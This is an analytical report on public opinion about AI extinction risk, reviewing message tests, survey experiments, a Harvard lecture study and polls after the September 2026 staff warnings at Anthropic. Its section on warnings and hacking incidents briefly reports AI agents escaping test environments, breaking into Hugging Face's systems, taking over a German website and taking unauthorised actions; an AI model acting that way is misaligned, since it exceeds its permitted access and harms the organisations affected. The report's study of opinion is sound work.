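Trippenbach and colleagues rely on a different route that does not require the public to fear extinction. Outrage over a chatbot that encouraged a suicide could lead to compulsory safety tests, outside audits and legal liability, and governments could later use the same powers against more dangerous systems. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that politicians might stop at age limits or parental controls. Engagious found support for testing and a kill switch even among people who did not fear a catastrophe,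 so the public may not be the main obstacle to this route.

### Whether the 2025 results survived the headlines

All of these studies collected their data before September 2026, when warnings from insiders dominated the news. The ranking of the eighteen messages comes from two days in October 2025, and the researchers suggest that inflation and living costs helped the messages about jobs, while worries about global security helped those about weapons. Weeks of headlines about extinction could since have helped the messages on that theme in the same way.

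AI had probably become more important to the public before then. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports a 2026 survey of 15 countries by Public First, in which just over a third of people ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration. AI ranked much higher there than in Seismic's survey, where it came last, but the countries and questions differed. American voters that summer still rarely named AI among their two most important issues. Futurion (2026), a Swedish think tank, and Seismic found that Swedes were gloomier about AI than people in the five countries had been a year earlier. Either the year or the country could explain the difference.

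Heavy coverage should put people off if they avoid reminders of death, but stories about real incidents and resignations should also make extinction easier to believe by giving people examples to remember. Repeating the October test with the same eighteen messages could show whether existential risk had moved up the ranking. But MaxDiff compares messages only with one another, so it would miss a general rise in alarm that made all of them more persuasive.

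## Experiments that show people expert warnings

Message tests like the one by Trippenbach and colleagues rank warnings against each other, but they can't show whether a warning changes what anyone believes. To find that out, researchers have to show people a warning and measure their views afterwards. In a randomised experiment, they choose at random who sees the warning, so a later difference between the groups must come from the warning or from luck. A before-and-after study is weaker because it can't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of answering the same questions twice. Biały and colleagues reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI and found that only 12.4% used survey experiments.

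### Articles and videos in 2022 and 2023

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to educate the public about threats to humanity's survival, ran an early study in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT. It recruited 500 Americans and Dutch people through the website Prolific and divided them into ten groups of 50, which read news articles or watched videos about the danger of AI. Before and after, participants ranked the events they thought could cause human extinction in the next century and estimated the chance that AI would do so.

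The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. On average, 40% of participants also ranked AI higher than before or named it for the first time, with a range from 26% to 64% depending on the item. That 40% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the Observatory counted everyone who moved AI up the list but did not subtract those who moved it down. Also, someone who has just watched a video about AI and extinction is likely to think of AI when asked what might cause extinction. The average estimate is a better measure because it includes falls as well as rises, but without a control group nobody can tell how much of the increase came from people giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

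In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, again 50 per item, and added a question that measured concern from 0 to 10.

| Item | Average rise in estimated chance of extinction by AI | Average rise in concern | Trusted the outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, article by Yudkowsky | 11 points | 1.3 | Over 80% |
| CNN | 9 points | 1.5 | Over 80% |
| CNBC | 9 points | 1.3 | Over 80% |
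| The Economist | About 8 points | 1.5 | Over 80% |
| Fox News, video | About 8 points | 0.7 | 62% |
| TIME, article by Barten and Yampolskiy | About 4 points | 1.3 | Over 80% |
| Fox News, article | About 4 points | 0.9 | 55% |

The Observatory concluded that warnings work better in outlets people trust. Concern rose least after the two Fox News items, but the Fox video raised estimates of extinction risk about as much as The Economist did, and one of the TIME articles had no more effect than the Fox article. The items also differed in length, argument and speaker, so the outlet may not explain why some had more effect than others.

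The article in which Yudkowsky predicted that everyone would die produced the largest rise in estimates. Seth Herd had warned that listeners would dismiss a speaker who sounded too certain, but there is no sign of that here. However, these readers had signed up for a survey, whereas someone who came across the article in a magazine could have stopped after the first paragraph.

Before they saw anything, 12.3% of the April participants named AI as a possible cause of extinction, compared with 6.9% in December. The Observatory reported this as 178% growth, but the increase was 78%. It suggested that news about ChatGPT was responsible. That is plausible, but the December study also recruited in the Netherlands, so the different samples may explain some of the change.

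### A lecture at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed the argument for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and then took audience questions for another 13. Kestin raised objections, including that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience's opinions changed.

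About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if nobody outside the AI companies did much to restrain them. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from the middle of one to the middle of the next. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 respondents, 54 gave the same answer both times.

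| Had heard or read about the arguments before | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The percentages at the top and bottom of the table are based on very few people. Nine of 15 newcomers moved up, and two of ten self-described experts moved down. Two people are too few to show that experts find the case less convincing after hearing it argued. But no expert moved up, and the chance of that would have been about 1% if experts had been as likely to move up as the rest of the audience. The simplest explanation is that they already knew the arguments.

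These ten people described themselves as experts, and they may have known the arguments well without working on AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety concepts were also the least concerned. At Harvard, by contrast, familiarity had no clear connection with people's estimates before the event, and those more familiar with the subject tended to give lower estimates afterwards.

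The audience was far from typical, and people who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title are probably willing to be persuaded by it. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 national poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction, a tenth of this audience's estimate before he spoke.

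The study had no control group, such as people who heard a lecture on something else. Some of the audience may have raised their estimates because they could tell what the speaker hoped for, although the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave early, the average change would be too high. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, when an hour of new arguments could have made some people feel they had known less than they thought. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two people who analysed the results.

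### The argument that extinction talk is a distraction

Some critics think it would be harmful in itself if warnings made people more afraid of extinction. In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today, according to *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public debates large risks. The critics argue that attention is limited, so people who worry about a superintelligence that nobody has built will worry less about biased hiring software, faked pornography or lost jobs. Some also suspect that this shift in attention suits the AI companies because they would rather discuss a hypothetical machine than the products they sell.

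*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps. Talk of existential risk supposedly has effects such as more hype, more investment and a larger public role for technology executives, and these effects supposedly draw attention away from present harms. Each step is open to doubt. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment, and the investment may have caused the talk of extinction rather than the reverse. Executives who argue for self-regulation could distract from present harms. So could warnings that are very abstract and openly play down today's problems, but many warnings are not that abstract and don't play down those problems.

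The critics could be making a claim about individuals, that a person who reads about extinction cares less about bias, or about institutions, that editors, donors and regulators have only so much space, money and time. Only the first claim is easy to test in a survey.

### Three experiments on distraction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports experiments with 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all recruited through Prolific. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its present harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in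 the style of The New York Times, so that they would differ in content but not in writing quality.

Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. The table compares people who read the existential headlines with those who read nothing. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05.

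| Rating | Study and scale | Difference in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
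| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, but only by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently distract people from present harms. In February, the ratings for present harms also rose, though the June results only weakly support this. Whatever they had read, people in the June study thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely.

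One result does suggest that warnings about extinction distract people from present harms. In May, people who had read about extinction gave present harms a rating 0.42 points lower out of ten for how much they would matter if they happened, and the adjusted p-value narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The larger June study did not repeat this result and found a slight increase instead. Its p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a fall of more than 0.2 points is unlikely. But the June participants were all American, and only the May study included Britons, so the evidence against distraction is weaker for Britain.

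The claim about individuals looks wrong for Americans, at least in the form that a few headlines about extinction make present harms seem less serious. But the questionnaire included questions about those harms, so even respondents preoccupied with extinction had to consider bias. The critics worry partly that people won't think about bias at all when nobody asks them about it. Ratings can't measure that kind of distraction, for the same reason that polls about extinction are a poor measure of how much it is on people's minds.

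The result does not test the claim about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as if it were human, accepts that the result counts against distraction in individuals, but lists funding, expertise, regulators' attention and institutional agendas as open questions. Allaham and colleagues' count showed that the press covered societal harms far more than existential risk. This partly answers the question for the press, but not for donors or officials.

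Hoes's claim was more cautious than the article's title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she said only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

### Scientists, journalists and company heads

None of these experiments varied who gave the warning while keeping the words the same. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, did so for a different danger, AI's harm to the environment. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a scientist or a journalist saying that AI was good or bad for the environment, or to read nothing. On a scale from −100 to 100, the bad news lowered people's view of AI's environmental effect by 28 points when it came from a scientist and 30 when it came from a journalist. The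 messenger made a clear difference to only one outcome, how much people wanted a fridge with AI in it.

This is weaker evidence against the importance of messengers than it seems, because the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on scientific authority. Neither messenger worked for an AI company or gave up anything to speak, so the experiment can't test the suggestion by Kasperson and colleagues that a resignation sends an especially strong signal.

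Brodeur and colleagues also found that worry can spread from one subject to another. People who read about the environmental effects of AI's energy use became about 10 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general. Campaigners who start with more immediate harms hope for this kind of spread, but greater pessimism about AI's effect on humanity is still far from a belief that AI threatens extinction.

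Warnings from company heads may be more divisive than warnings from scientists. In Engagious's focus groups, the company heads' warnings persuaded liberals but not conservatives. Appealing to experts may also work no better than other arguments. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, an advocate of public campaigns about AI, 100 Americans each read one of four short texts. One reported that experts were worried, and the others explained the danger or told a story of gradually losing control. Overall, 79% said they had become more concerned, but the differences between the texts could have been due to chance. With about 25 people per text, only a very large difference would have been detectable. Wilson also asked people how much their concern had changed instead of measuring it before and after, and 20 of the participants were his friends and relatives.

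Telling people how far climate scientists agree makes their estimates of that agreement much more accurate, but tends to change their own worry only a little. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments on messages saying that scientists agree about beneficial uses of AI. The messages raised people's estimates of scientific agreement, which led to more favourable beliefs and more hope, and in turn to more support for AI research. AI experts disagree about the risk of human extinction from AI, so an honest message about expert opinion on that risk would have to report the disagreement.

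### How long the effects last

Kestin and Soares questioned their audience directly after the event, and the Existential Risk Observatory questioned participants as soon as they had finished reading or watching. Hoes and Gilardi reported no later follow-up. All three studies therefore describe a first reaction. The Observatory wrote that, in earlier research, about half of such effects tended to persist. If that held for its own study, the rise of nearly seven points would shrink to about three and a half, but the effects of warnings about extinction by AI may not follow the same pattern.

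Concern about extinction faded in YouGov's polls after the warnings of spring 2023. But someone who buys the book after a lecture, or argues about it with friends, will keep encountering the same ideas. Confidence rose most among the Harvard newcomers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, and people who feel sure of a new opinion may hold it longer.

### Why real news may work differently

A warning can change opinions in an experiment without measurably changing national polls, because everyone in the experiment's warning group gets the warning, whereas most people miss most news. In Zaller's terms, the chance of receiving the message is close to 1 in the experiment. Suppose that reading an article raises the average estimate by 6.8 points, that one adult in five reads such an article, and that half the effect survives until the next poll. The national average would rise by 6.8 × 0.2 × 0.5,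 or about 0.7 points, which is too small for an ordinary poll to detect.

Experiments also tend to show people warnings without critics' replies. A newspaper reader may find a sceptical scientist quoted later in the same article, or hear a party leader dismiss the idea that evening. The Harvard audience heard Kestin's objections, which is closer to ordinary debate than reading five headlines on a single theme, but they had come to hear one side.

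In other ways a survey probably understates what news can do. Five headlines take a minute or two to read, while a big story lasts for weeks and reaches people again through friends. By 2024 many people in the control groups must also have heard that AI might kill everyone, so Hoes and Gilardi could measure only what five more headlines added. A first warning may have had a larger effect. The newcomers at Harvard changed their views more than the rest of the audience, which fits this explanation.

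A questionnaire that mentions extinction to everyone, including the control group, also hides any agenda-setting effect. Rewritten headlines also leave out the event that prompted the story, such as a scientist resigning or a model breaking into a company's computers.

A warning's timing may matter as much as its content. Fortune (2026) argued that Geoffrey Hinton had to persuade people on the merits of his warning alone in May 2023, because there was not yet a public backlash against AI. If so, the headlines that Hoes and Gilardi used in 2024 might have had a larger effect two years later, when many more Americans were angry about data centres and jobs.

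## The staff warnings of September 2026 and the polls that followed

Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September 2026. Researchers had left AI companies with dire warnings before, but this time colleagues still at the company immediately agreed with him. Within two weeks the heads of three AI companies had backed some kind of slowdown, and about seven in ten Americans said they had followed the news. Experiments with headlines or lectures can't reproduce an event like that. If expert warnings can change national opinion quickly, the change should appear in that autumn's polls.

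### Coxon's posts and his colleagues' replies

Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from enormous amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a series of posts on X, which TheWrap (2026) quoted, he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had, but believed they must reach superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly. He urged other researchers to consider whether to stay quiet or call for different conditions.

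Coxon also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that the public hears a milder version. He said many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Nate Soares had made much the same complaint a year earlier. Outsiders can't check what people told Coxon in private.

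Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. He thought the risk from present models was low, but he worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. He said this was happening faster than the company had expected.

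Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic working on overseeing AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that senior employees were generally more concerned than junior ones. That supports Coxon's claim about private fear, though it is one employee's impression. Marks wrote that many staff "desperately want to slow down", but that the companies kept going because of commercial incentives and a belief that their rivals were less responsible.

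In July, more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow the automated development of AI, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. The letter is broader evidence of opinion in the industry than the warnings of two safety researchers at one company, but someone could sign it without expecting extinction.

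Nolan points out that earlier public resignations had mostly embarrassed OpenAI, while Anthropic, which presents itself as the company most concerned with safety, had largely escaped them. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical respondent had already given a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. Coxon and Hubinger therefore gave the public little new evidence about AI itself, but they added testimony about what insiders believe. Kasperson and colleagues had listed resignations for reasons of conscience among the events likely to alarm people most, so the September warnings were a rough test of their idea on a whole country.

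### The company heads and the president

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published an essay in favour of slowing the development of new models. The Blaze reported that the staff warnings had prompted the essay, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed it was time to pace the work. This was only a partial reversal, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and more than 100 other technology companies had signed an open letter in late August asking for collective action to prepare the world for superintelligence.

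On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. Anyone following the subject that day could read this news alongside the warning that AI might kill everyone.

Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because he wanted America to lead the race, and he has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to ABC News. Americans therefore heard the heads of the leading companies ask for restraint while their president dismissed the warnings behind that request.

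### Coverage and doubts

CBS, the BBC, The Guardian and Axios all covered Hubinger's estimate, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog essay on why people who believe the warnings carry on as before. In Britain, the talk radio station LBC covered Coxon's resignation alongside recent reports of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) breaking out of their test environments. Later that month, King Charles spoke to technology leaders about the "existential dangers" of AI falling into the wrong hands, a warning about misuse rather than AI escaping control.

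Coxon expected people to call his warning a marketing stunt, and in the same posts he denied that it was one. The suspicion has some basis. Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was preparing its own offering. Telling investors that a product may soon outthink the human race also tells them that it is powerful. Although Coxon was attacking Anthropic, he described it much as it describes itself, as a company that understands the danger and races only because its rivals are worse.

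Marketing is a poor explanation for the staff posts. Coxon had given up his job and accused the company of irresponsibility. Hubinger said it had no plan for the central technical problem, and Marks blamed commercial incentives for the danger. A company about to sell shares would be unlikely to choose those messages. Marketing is a more plausible motive for executives, who can call for a slowdown they don't expect to have to carry out.

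People who asked how AI could kill anyone got only a partial answer. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) quoted Coxon's prediction that superhuman systems would soon "hack anything" and acquire power and resources. Hubinger described one way such systems might arise. Neither explained the last step, how a system with that power would cause human extinction. Someone who had found that last step implausible in 2023 had little reason to change their mind, although the summer's hacking incidents did make the hacking easier to picture.

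### The Reuters/Ipsos series

The best American evidence on public opinion after the warnings comes from a question that Reuters and Ipsos had asked since March 2026, about whether AI is having a positive or negative impact on society. In a four-day online poll that ended on 20 September, 39% said negative, up from 36% in August and the highest share so far. Another 11% said positive, and the other half were not sure or gave no answer. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 69% of those polled had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight.

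A rise of three points may only reflect who happened to answer. The poll had 1,277 respondents and a published margin of error of three points. That margin applies to a single percentage. The difference between two polls is less certain, because chance affects both of them. If the August poll was about the same size, the margin for the difference is

1.96 × √(0.39 × 0.61 ÷ 1,277 + 0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 1,277) ≈ 0.038

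or about ±3.8 points. Each fraction under the square root measures the chance variation in one poll, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a range that should contain the true difference 95% of the time. The range here runs from a fall of about one point to a rise of nearly seven. If opinion had not changed at all, two polls of this size would still differ by three points or more about 12% of the time. The formula also assumes simple random samples. Ipsos's published margin is slightly wider than a simple random sample of 1,277 people would give, so the true uncertainty is probably nearer four points.

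It would be just as wrong to conclude that nothing happened, because Reuters and Ipsos would have needed about 4,100 people in each poll to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of three points. The record high doesn't settle whether opinion changed either. If they had asked the question once a month from March to September while opinion stayed the same, the last of the seven readings would still have been the highest about one time in seven.

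The poll is more useful for ruling out a large shift. If everyone whose answer changed was among the 69% who had followed the news, a three-point rise would mean that a net shift of about 4% of them had moved to "negative", or about 10% at the top of the range. In Zaller's terms, most of the public received some version of the message, so people missing the news can't be the main reason the change was small.

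That conclusion needs qualifying, because people often overstate how closely they follow the news, and Reuters and Ipsos asked about the companies' calls for a slowdown, not about Coxon or extinction. The trend question is also poorly suited to this purpose, since someone who decides in September that AI might kill everyone in ten years may still think its impact on society today is mixed.

Another repeated question is closer to the subject of the warnings. In October 2026, 62% of American voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control and endanger humankind, about the same as in August 2025. The period between the two polls included a best-selling book on extinction, the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, the sponsored videos, the hacking incidents and the staff warnings, but together these seem to have made little difference to the answer.

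The earlier poll covered 4,446 adults and had a margin of error of about two points, according to The Daily Star's *US adults fear AI could steal jobs, Reuters poll shows*. If the October sample was about the size of September's, a rise of much more than three points would probably have been visible. But voters are older on average than adults in general, and older Americans have been less afraid of extinction, so if the earlier figure covers all adults, the age difference could hide a slightly larger rise.

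Two similar-looking figures don't belong in this series because they come from different questions. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reported that 67% in the August 2025 poll said AI would have unpredictable consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control. The difference between that figure and October's 62% isn't evidence of a fall, because the August statement wasn't about danger to humankind. The 61% that Reuters reported in May 2023 concerned a threat to civilisation. Still, all three results suggest that belief in a serious danger was widespread before any insider at Anthropic spoke up. SmarterArticles makes the same point with a YouGov survey from October 2025, in which 53% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity.

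If someone already agreed with such a statement and a resignation turned their vague belief into a daily worry, polls of this kind would not record the change.

### YouGov's American findings

YouGov's reports give a stronger impression of change. YouGov polled Americans for The Economist from 18 to 21 September, finishing a day after Reuters and Ipsos, and published the results as *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The two polls are compatible, because people can come to see AI's risks as serious without deciding that its overall effect is negative, especially if they expect big benefits. A real rise of five or six points would also fall within the sampling error of the Reuters/Ipsos result.

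YouGov also repeated its question about AI ending humanity that month. In June 2025, national concern had still been slightly below its 2023 level. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were now concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while concern among conservatives had hardly changed. If liberals are about a quarter of American adults, the increase among them alone would add between four and five points to the national figure. The total change could be higher or lower, depending on how concern changed among moderates.

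A comparison between 2023 and 2026 can't show when the change happened, however. Liberals may have become more worried in September, during the summer or at any time since the middle of 2025. Other polls had shown the same trend well before Coxon resigned. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good had risen by eight points in the year to summer 2026, as companies and schools adopted AI, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. At that pace, the share would rise by about two thirds of a point a month even if nobody had issued a warning, and only the part of the September rise above that would need explaining.

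Quinnipiac University polls had also found opinion worsening on AI in education, a subject that has little to do with extinction. In March 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in education, up from 54% eleven months earlier. Quinnipiac published another poll at the end of September, but any change since March would be hard to attribute to the staff warnings, because the hacking incidents happened in the same six months.

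### Britain

Most Britons were already concerned about the threat from AI before the September warnings. In December 2025, YouGov asked 1,287 adults whether they were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. Three quarters said yes, but only 29% were very concerned. One in five were not very concerned or not concerned at all. Because so few were unconcerned, any increase in concern in Britain would have to come mainly from people moving from "somewhat" to "very" concerned.

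YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* in the week of the warnings, but British opinion, like American opinion, seems to have been getting gloomier already. Ipsos's preview of its international trends survey (Ipsos, 2026) showed British anxiety about technology at a record level. Ipsos released the preview by 12 September, so it had probably done most or all of the interviews before Coxon resigned.

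In an Opinium poll, almost one in four Britons said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings that it could one day threaten humanity, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. About a third of people aged 18 to 34 said the same. The vast majority of those who had changed their behaviour had cut back rather than stopped. Priya Minhas of Opinium concluded that the debate was reaching the public and affecting what people did as well as what they thought.

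That would be a remarkable effect for a few weeks of news, but people are often poor judges of why they do things, and the question gave them the warnings as a reason. Many Britons had already told King's College London in June that they limited their use of AI, mostly for other reasons. Some of them may have told Opinium in September that the warnings had caused this habit. Records of how often people opened a chatbot before and after 8 September would be much better evidence.

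The clearest before-and-after change in Britain is among companies. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) regularly asks firms with ten or more employees what might disrupt their supply chains over the next year. ABC Money's *ONS survey finds firms increasingly worried about cyber attacks* (2026) reported that the share naming AI rose from 5% in September to 12% in late October. The October survey was answered by 9,628 businesses of every size. Even if only 1,000 of them had ten or more employees, the margin of error for the difference would be about 2.4 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

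The reasons for the firms' concern are less clear. Concern about cyber attacks rose by five points over the same period, to 21%, which suggests that managers may have been thinking about AI as a tool for hackers. They are unlikely to have reported a fear of human extinction as a supply-chain problem. More firms also expected higher transport and material costs, so part of the increase may reflect general pessimism. The ONS advises caution with these figures, which it classes as still in development.

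### Warnings and hacking incidents

Coxon resigned after a summer in which AI systems had caused trouble outside the laboratory. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The weekend before the resignation, Reuters revealed that a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a collaboratively edited German website earlier in the year. Models that Anthropic was testing had also taken unauthorised actions in the real world.

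People may have reacted to these events rather than to what anyone said about them. The dates of the polls help to separate the two reactions.

| Repeated question | Earlier reading | Later reading | News in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, US: AI will do more harm than good in education | 54% (April 2025) | 64% (March 2026) | Neither the July break-in nor the staff warnings |
| Pew, US: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) | Neither the July break-in nor the staff warnings |
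| Reuters/Ipsos, US: AI has a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) | The staff warnings, the company heads' replies and the story about the German website |
| Reuters/Ipsos, US: AI could get out of control and endanger humankind | About the same as the later reading (August 2025) | 62% of voters (October 2026) | The summer's incidents and the staff warnings |
| ONS, UK firms: AI could disrupt supply chains | 5% (September 2026) | 12% (late October 2026) | Weeks of debate after the warnings |

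Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) draws on interviews from 22 to 28 June, before the break-in at Hugging Face. The large rise on Quinnipiac's question about education came even earlier. So neither the incidents nor the warnings can have caused opinion to start worsening.

The August Reuters/Ipsos poll came after the July break-in, so its 36% should already include any immediate effect of that event. The change to 39% therefore mostly measures the effect of September's news. It is the cleanest comparison available, but the change is too small to distinguish from chance. Reuters's story about the German website also appeared between the two polls, and nobody can say how much it contributed.

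News can also affect opinion some time after it breaks. Most people in Engagious's August focus groups had not yet heard of the Hugging Face incident. The staff warnings then gave journalists a reason to bring it up again. Marks wrote that models from several developers had hacked their way out of secure test environments and into real companies. Some people must have learned about the break-in through the warnings, and others may have believed the warnings because of the break-in. The timing of a poll cannot separate the effects of the two events on these people.

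To separate the effects of the resignation and the break-in, researchers could randomly assign people to read about one, the other, both or neither, and then compare their opinions. If the resignation had an effect only on people who also read about the break-in, that would suggest that insiders' warnings change opinions only when there is an incident to point to. There is a hint of this in Engagious's focus groups with conservatives.

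### What had changed by the end of October

Concern about extinction faded after the warnings of spring 2023, but YouGov's polls did not show the decline until late 2024. The surveys after September 2026 stop at the end of October, too early to tell whether concern was fading again. Reuters and Ipsos could partly answer this by repeating both of their trend questions over the winter with larger samples.

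The kinds of harm that worried Britons seem to have changed little. In June, the negative effects people named most often were difficulty telling whether news was fake (81%), use of personal data without consent (77%) and a greater chance of cybercrime (63%) (ONS, 2026). At the end of October, seven weeks after the resignation, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* still found that concern centred on privacy and trust. Half the population was using AI every week.

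## Whether AI risk is becoming a party issue

National averages moved little in autumn 2026, but averages can stay the same while the parties diverge. Seth Herd warned in 2023 that AI might divide the parties as climate change had. By October 2026 this had partly happened. Democrats were clearly more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction, whereas in 2023 fear of AI had been slightly more common on the right. But conservatives' fear of extinction had hardly changed in three years, and most Republicans still wanted more regulation.

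### How the gap opened

In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the following month, 70% of Donald Trump's 2020 voters and 60% of Joe Biden's said AI threatened humanity (Gizmodo, *70% of Trump Voters Think AI Threatens Humanity, Poll Finds*). *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a reader's comment on the YouGov poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that the issue could still become partisan.

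In September 2026, YouGov found that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned. Almost all of the new gap came from liberals.

The October poll for ABC and The Washington Post found a similar pattern. ABC News reported that 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction. Ipsos asked only half the sample some of its questions. Even if this was one of them, and each party made up about 30% of respondents, the margin of error on the 16-point gap between Democrats and Republicans would be between six and seven points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

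Pew Research Center's yearly question about AI in daily life shows when Democrats became more worried than Republicans. The table gives the share of each party who were more concerned than excited, from *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

| Year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% |
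| 2023 | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% |

Nationally, concern was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, but it fell ten points among Republicans and rose ten points among Democrats. Most of the change was among liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties hardly changed. This is roughly what Zaller's model predicts when elites disagree, since people with firm political views tend to follow politics closely.

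Democrats became gloomier about jobs as well as extinction. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 58% in 2024 to 75% in 2026, while the Republican share went from 70% to 68%.

These polls compare different people at different times, so they can't show that anyone changed their mind. Some people who were already worried about AI may have started calling themselves liberals or Democrats. Age may also contribute, because young Americans lean Democratic and have become more worried about AI than older Americans.

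### Questions that divide the parties and questions that don't

Several polls found little or no party divide. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, which runs online psychology studies, found that political alignment had no significant effect on Americans' overall concern about AI, although conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination. After its poll of 16 to 18 September 2026, CBS News reported that views of AI "don't closely follow age or partisanship".

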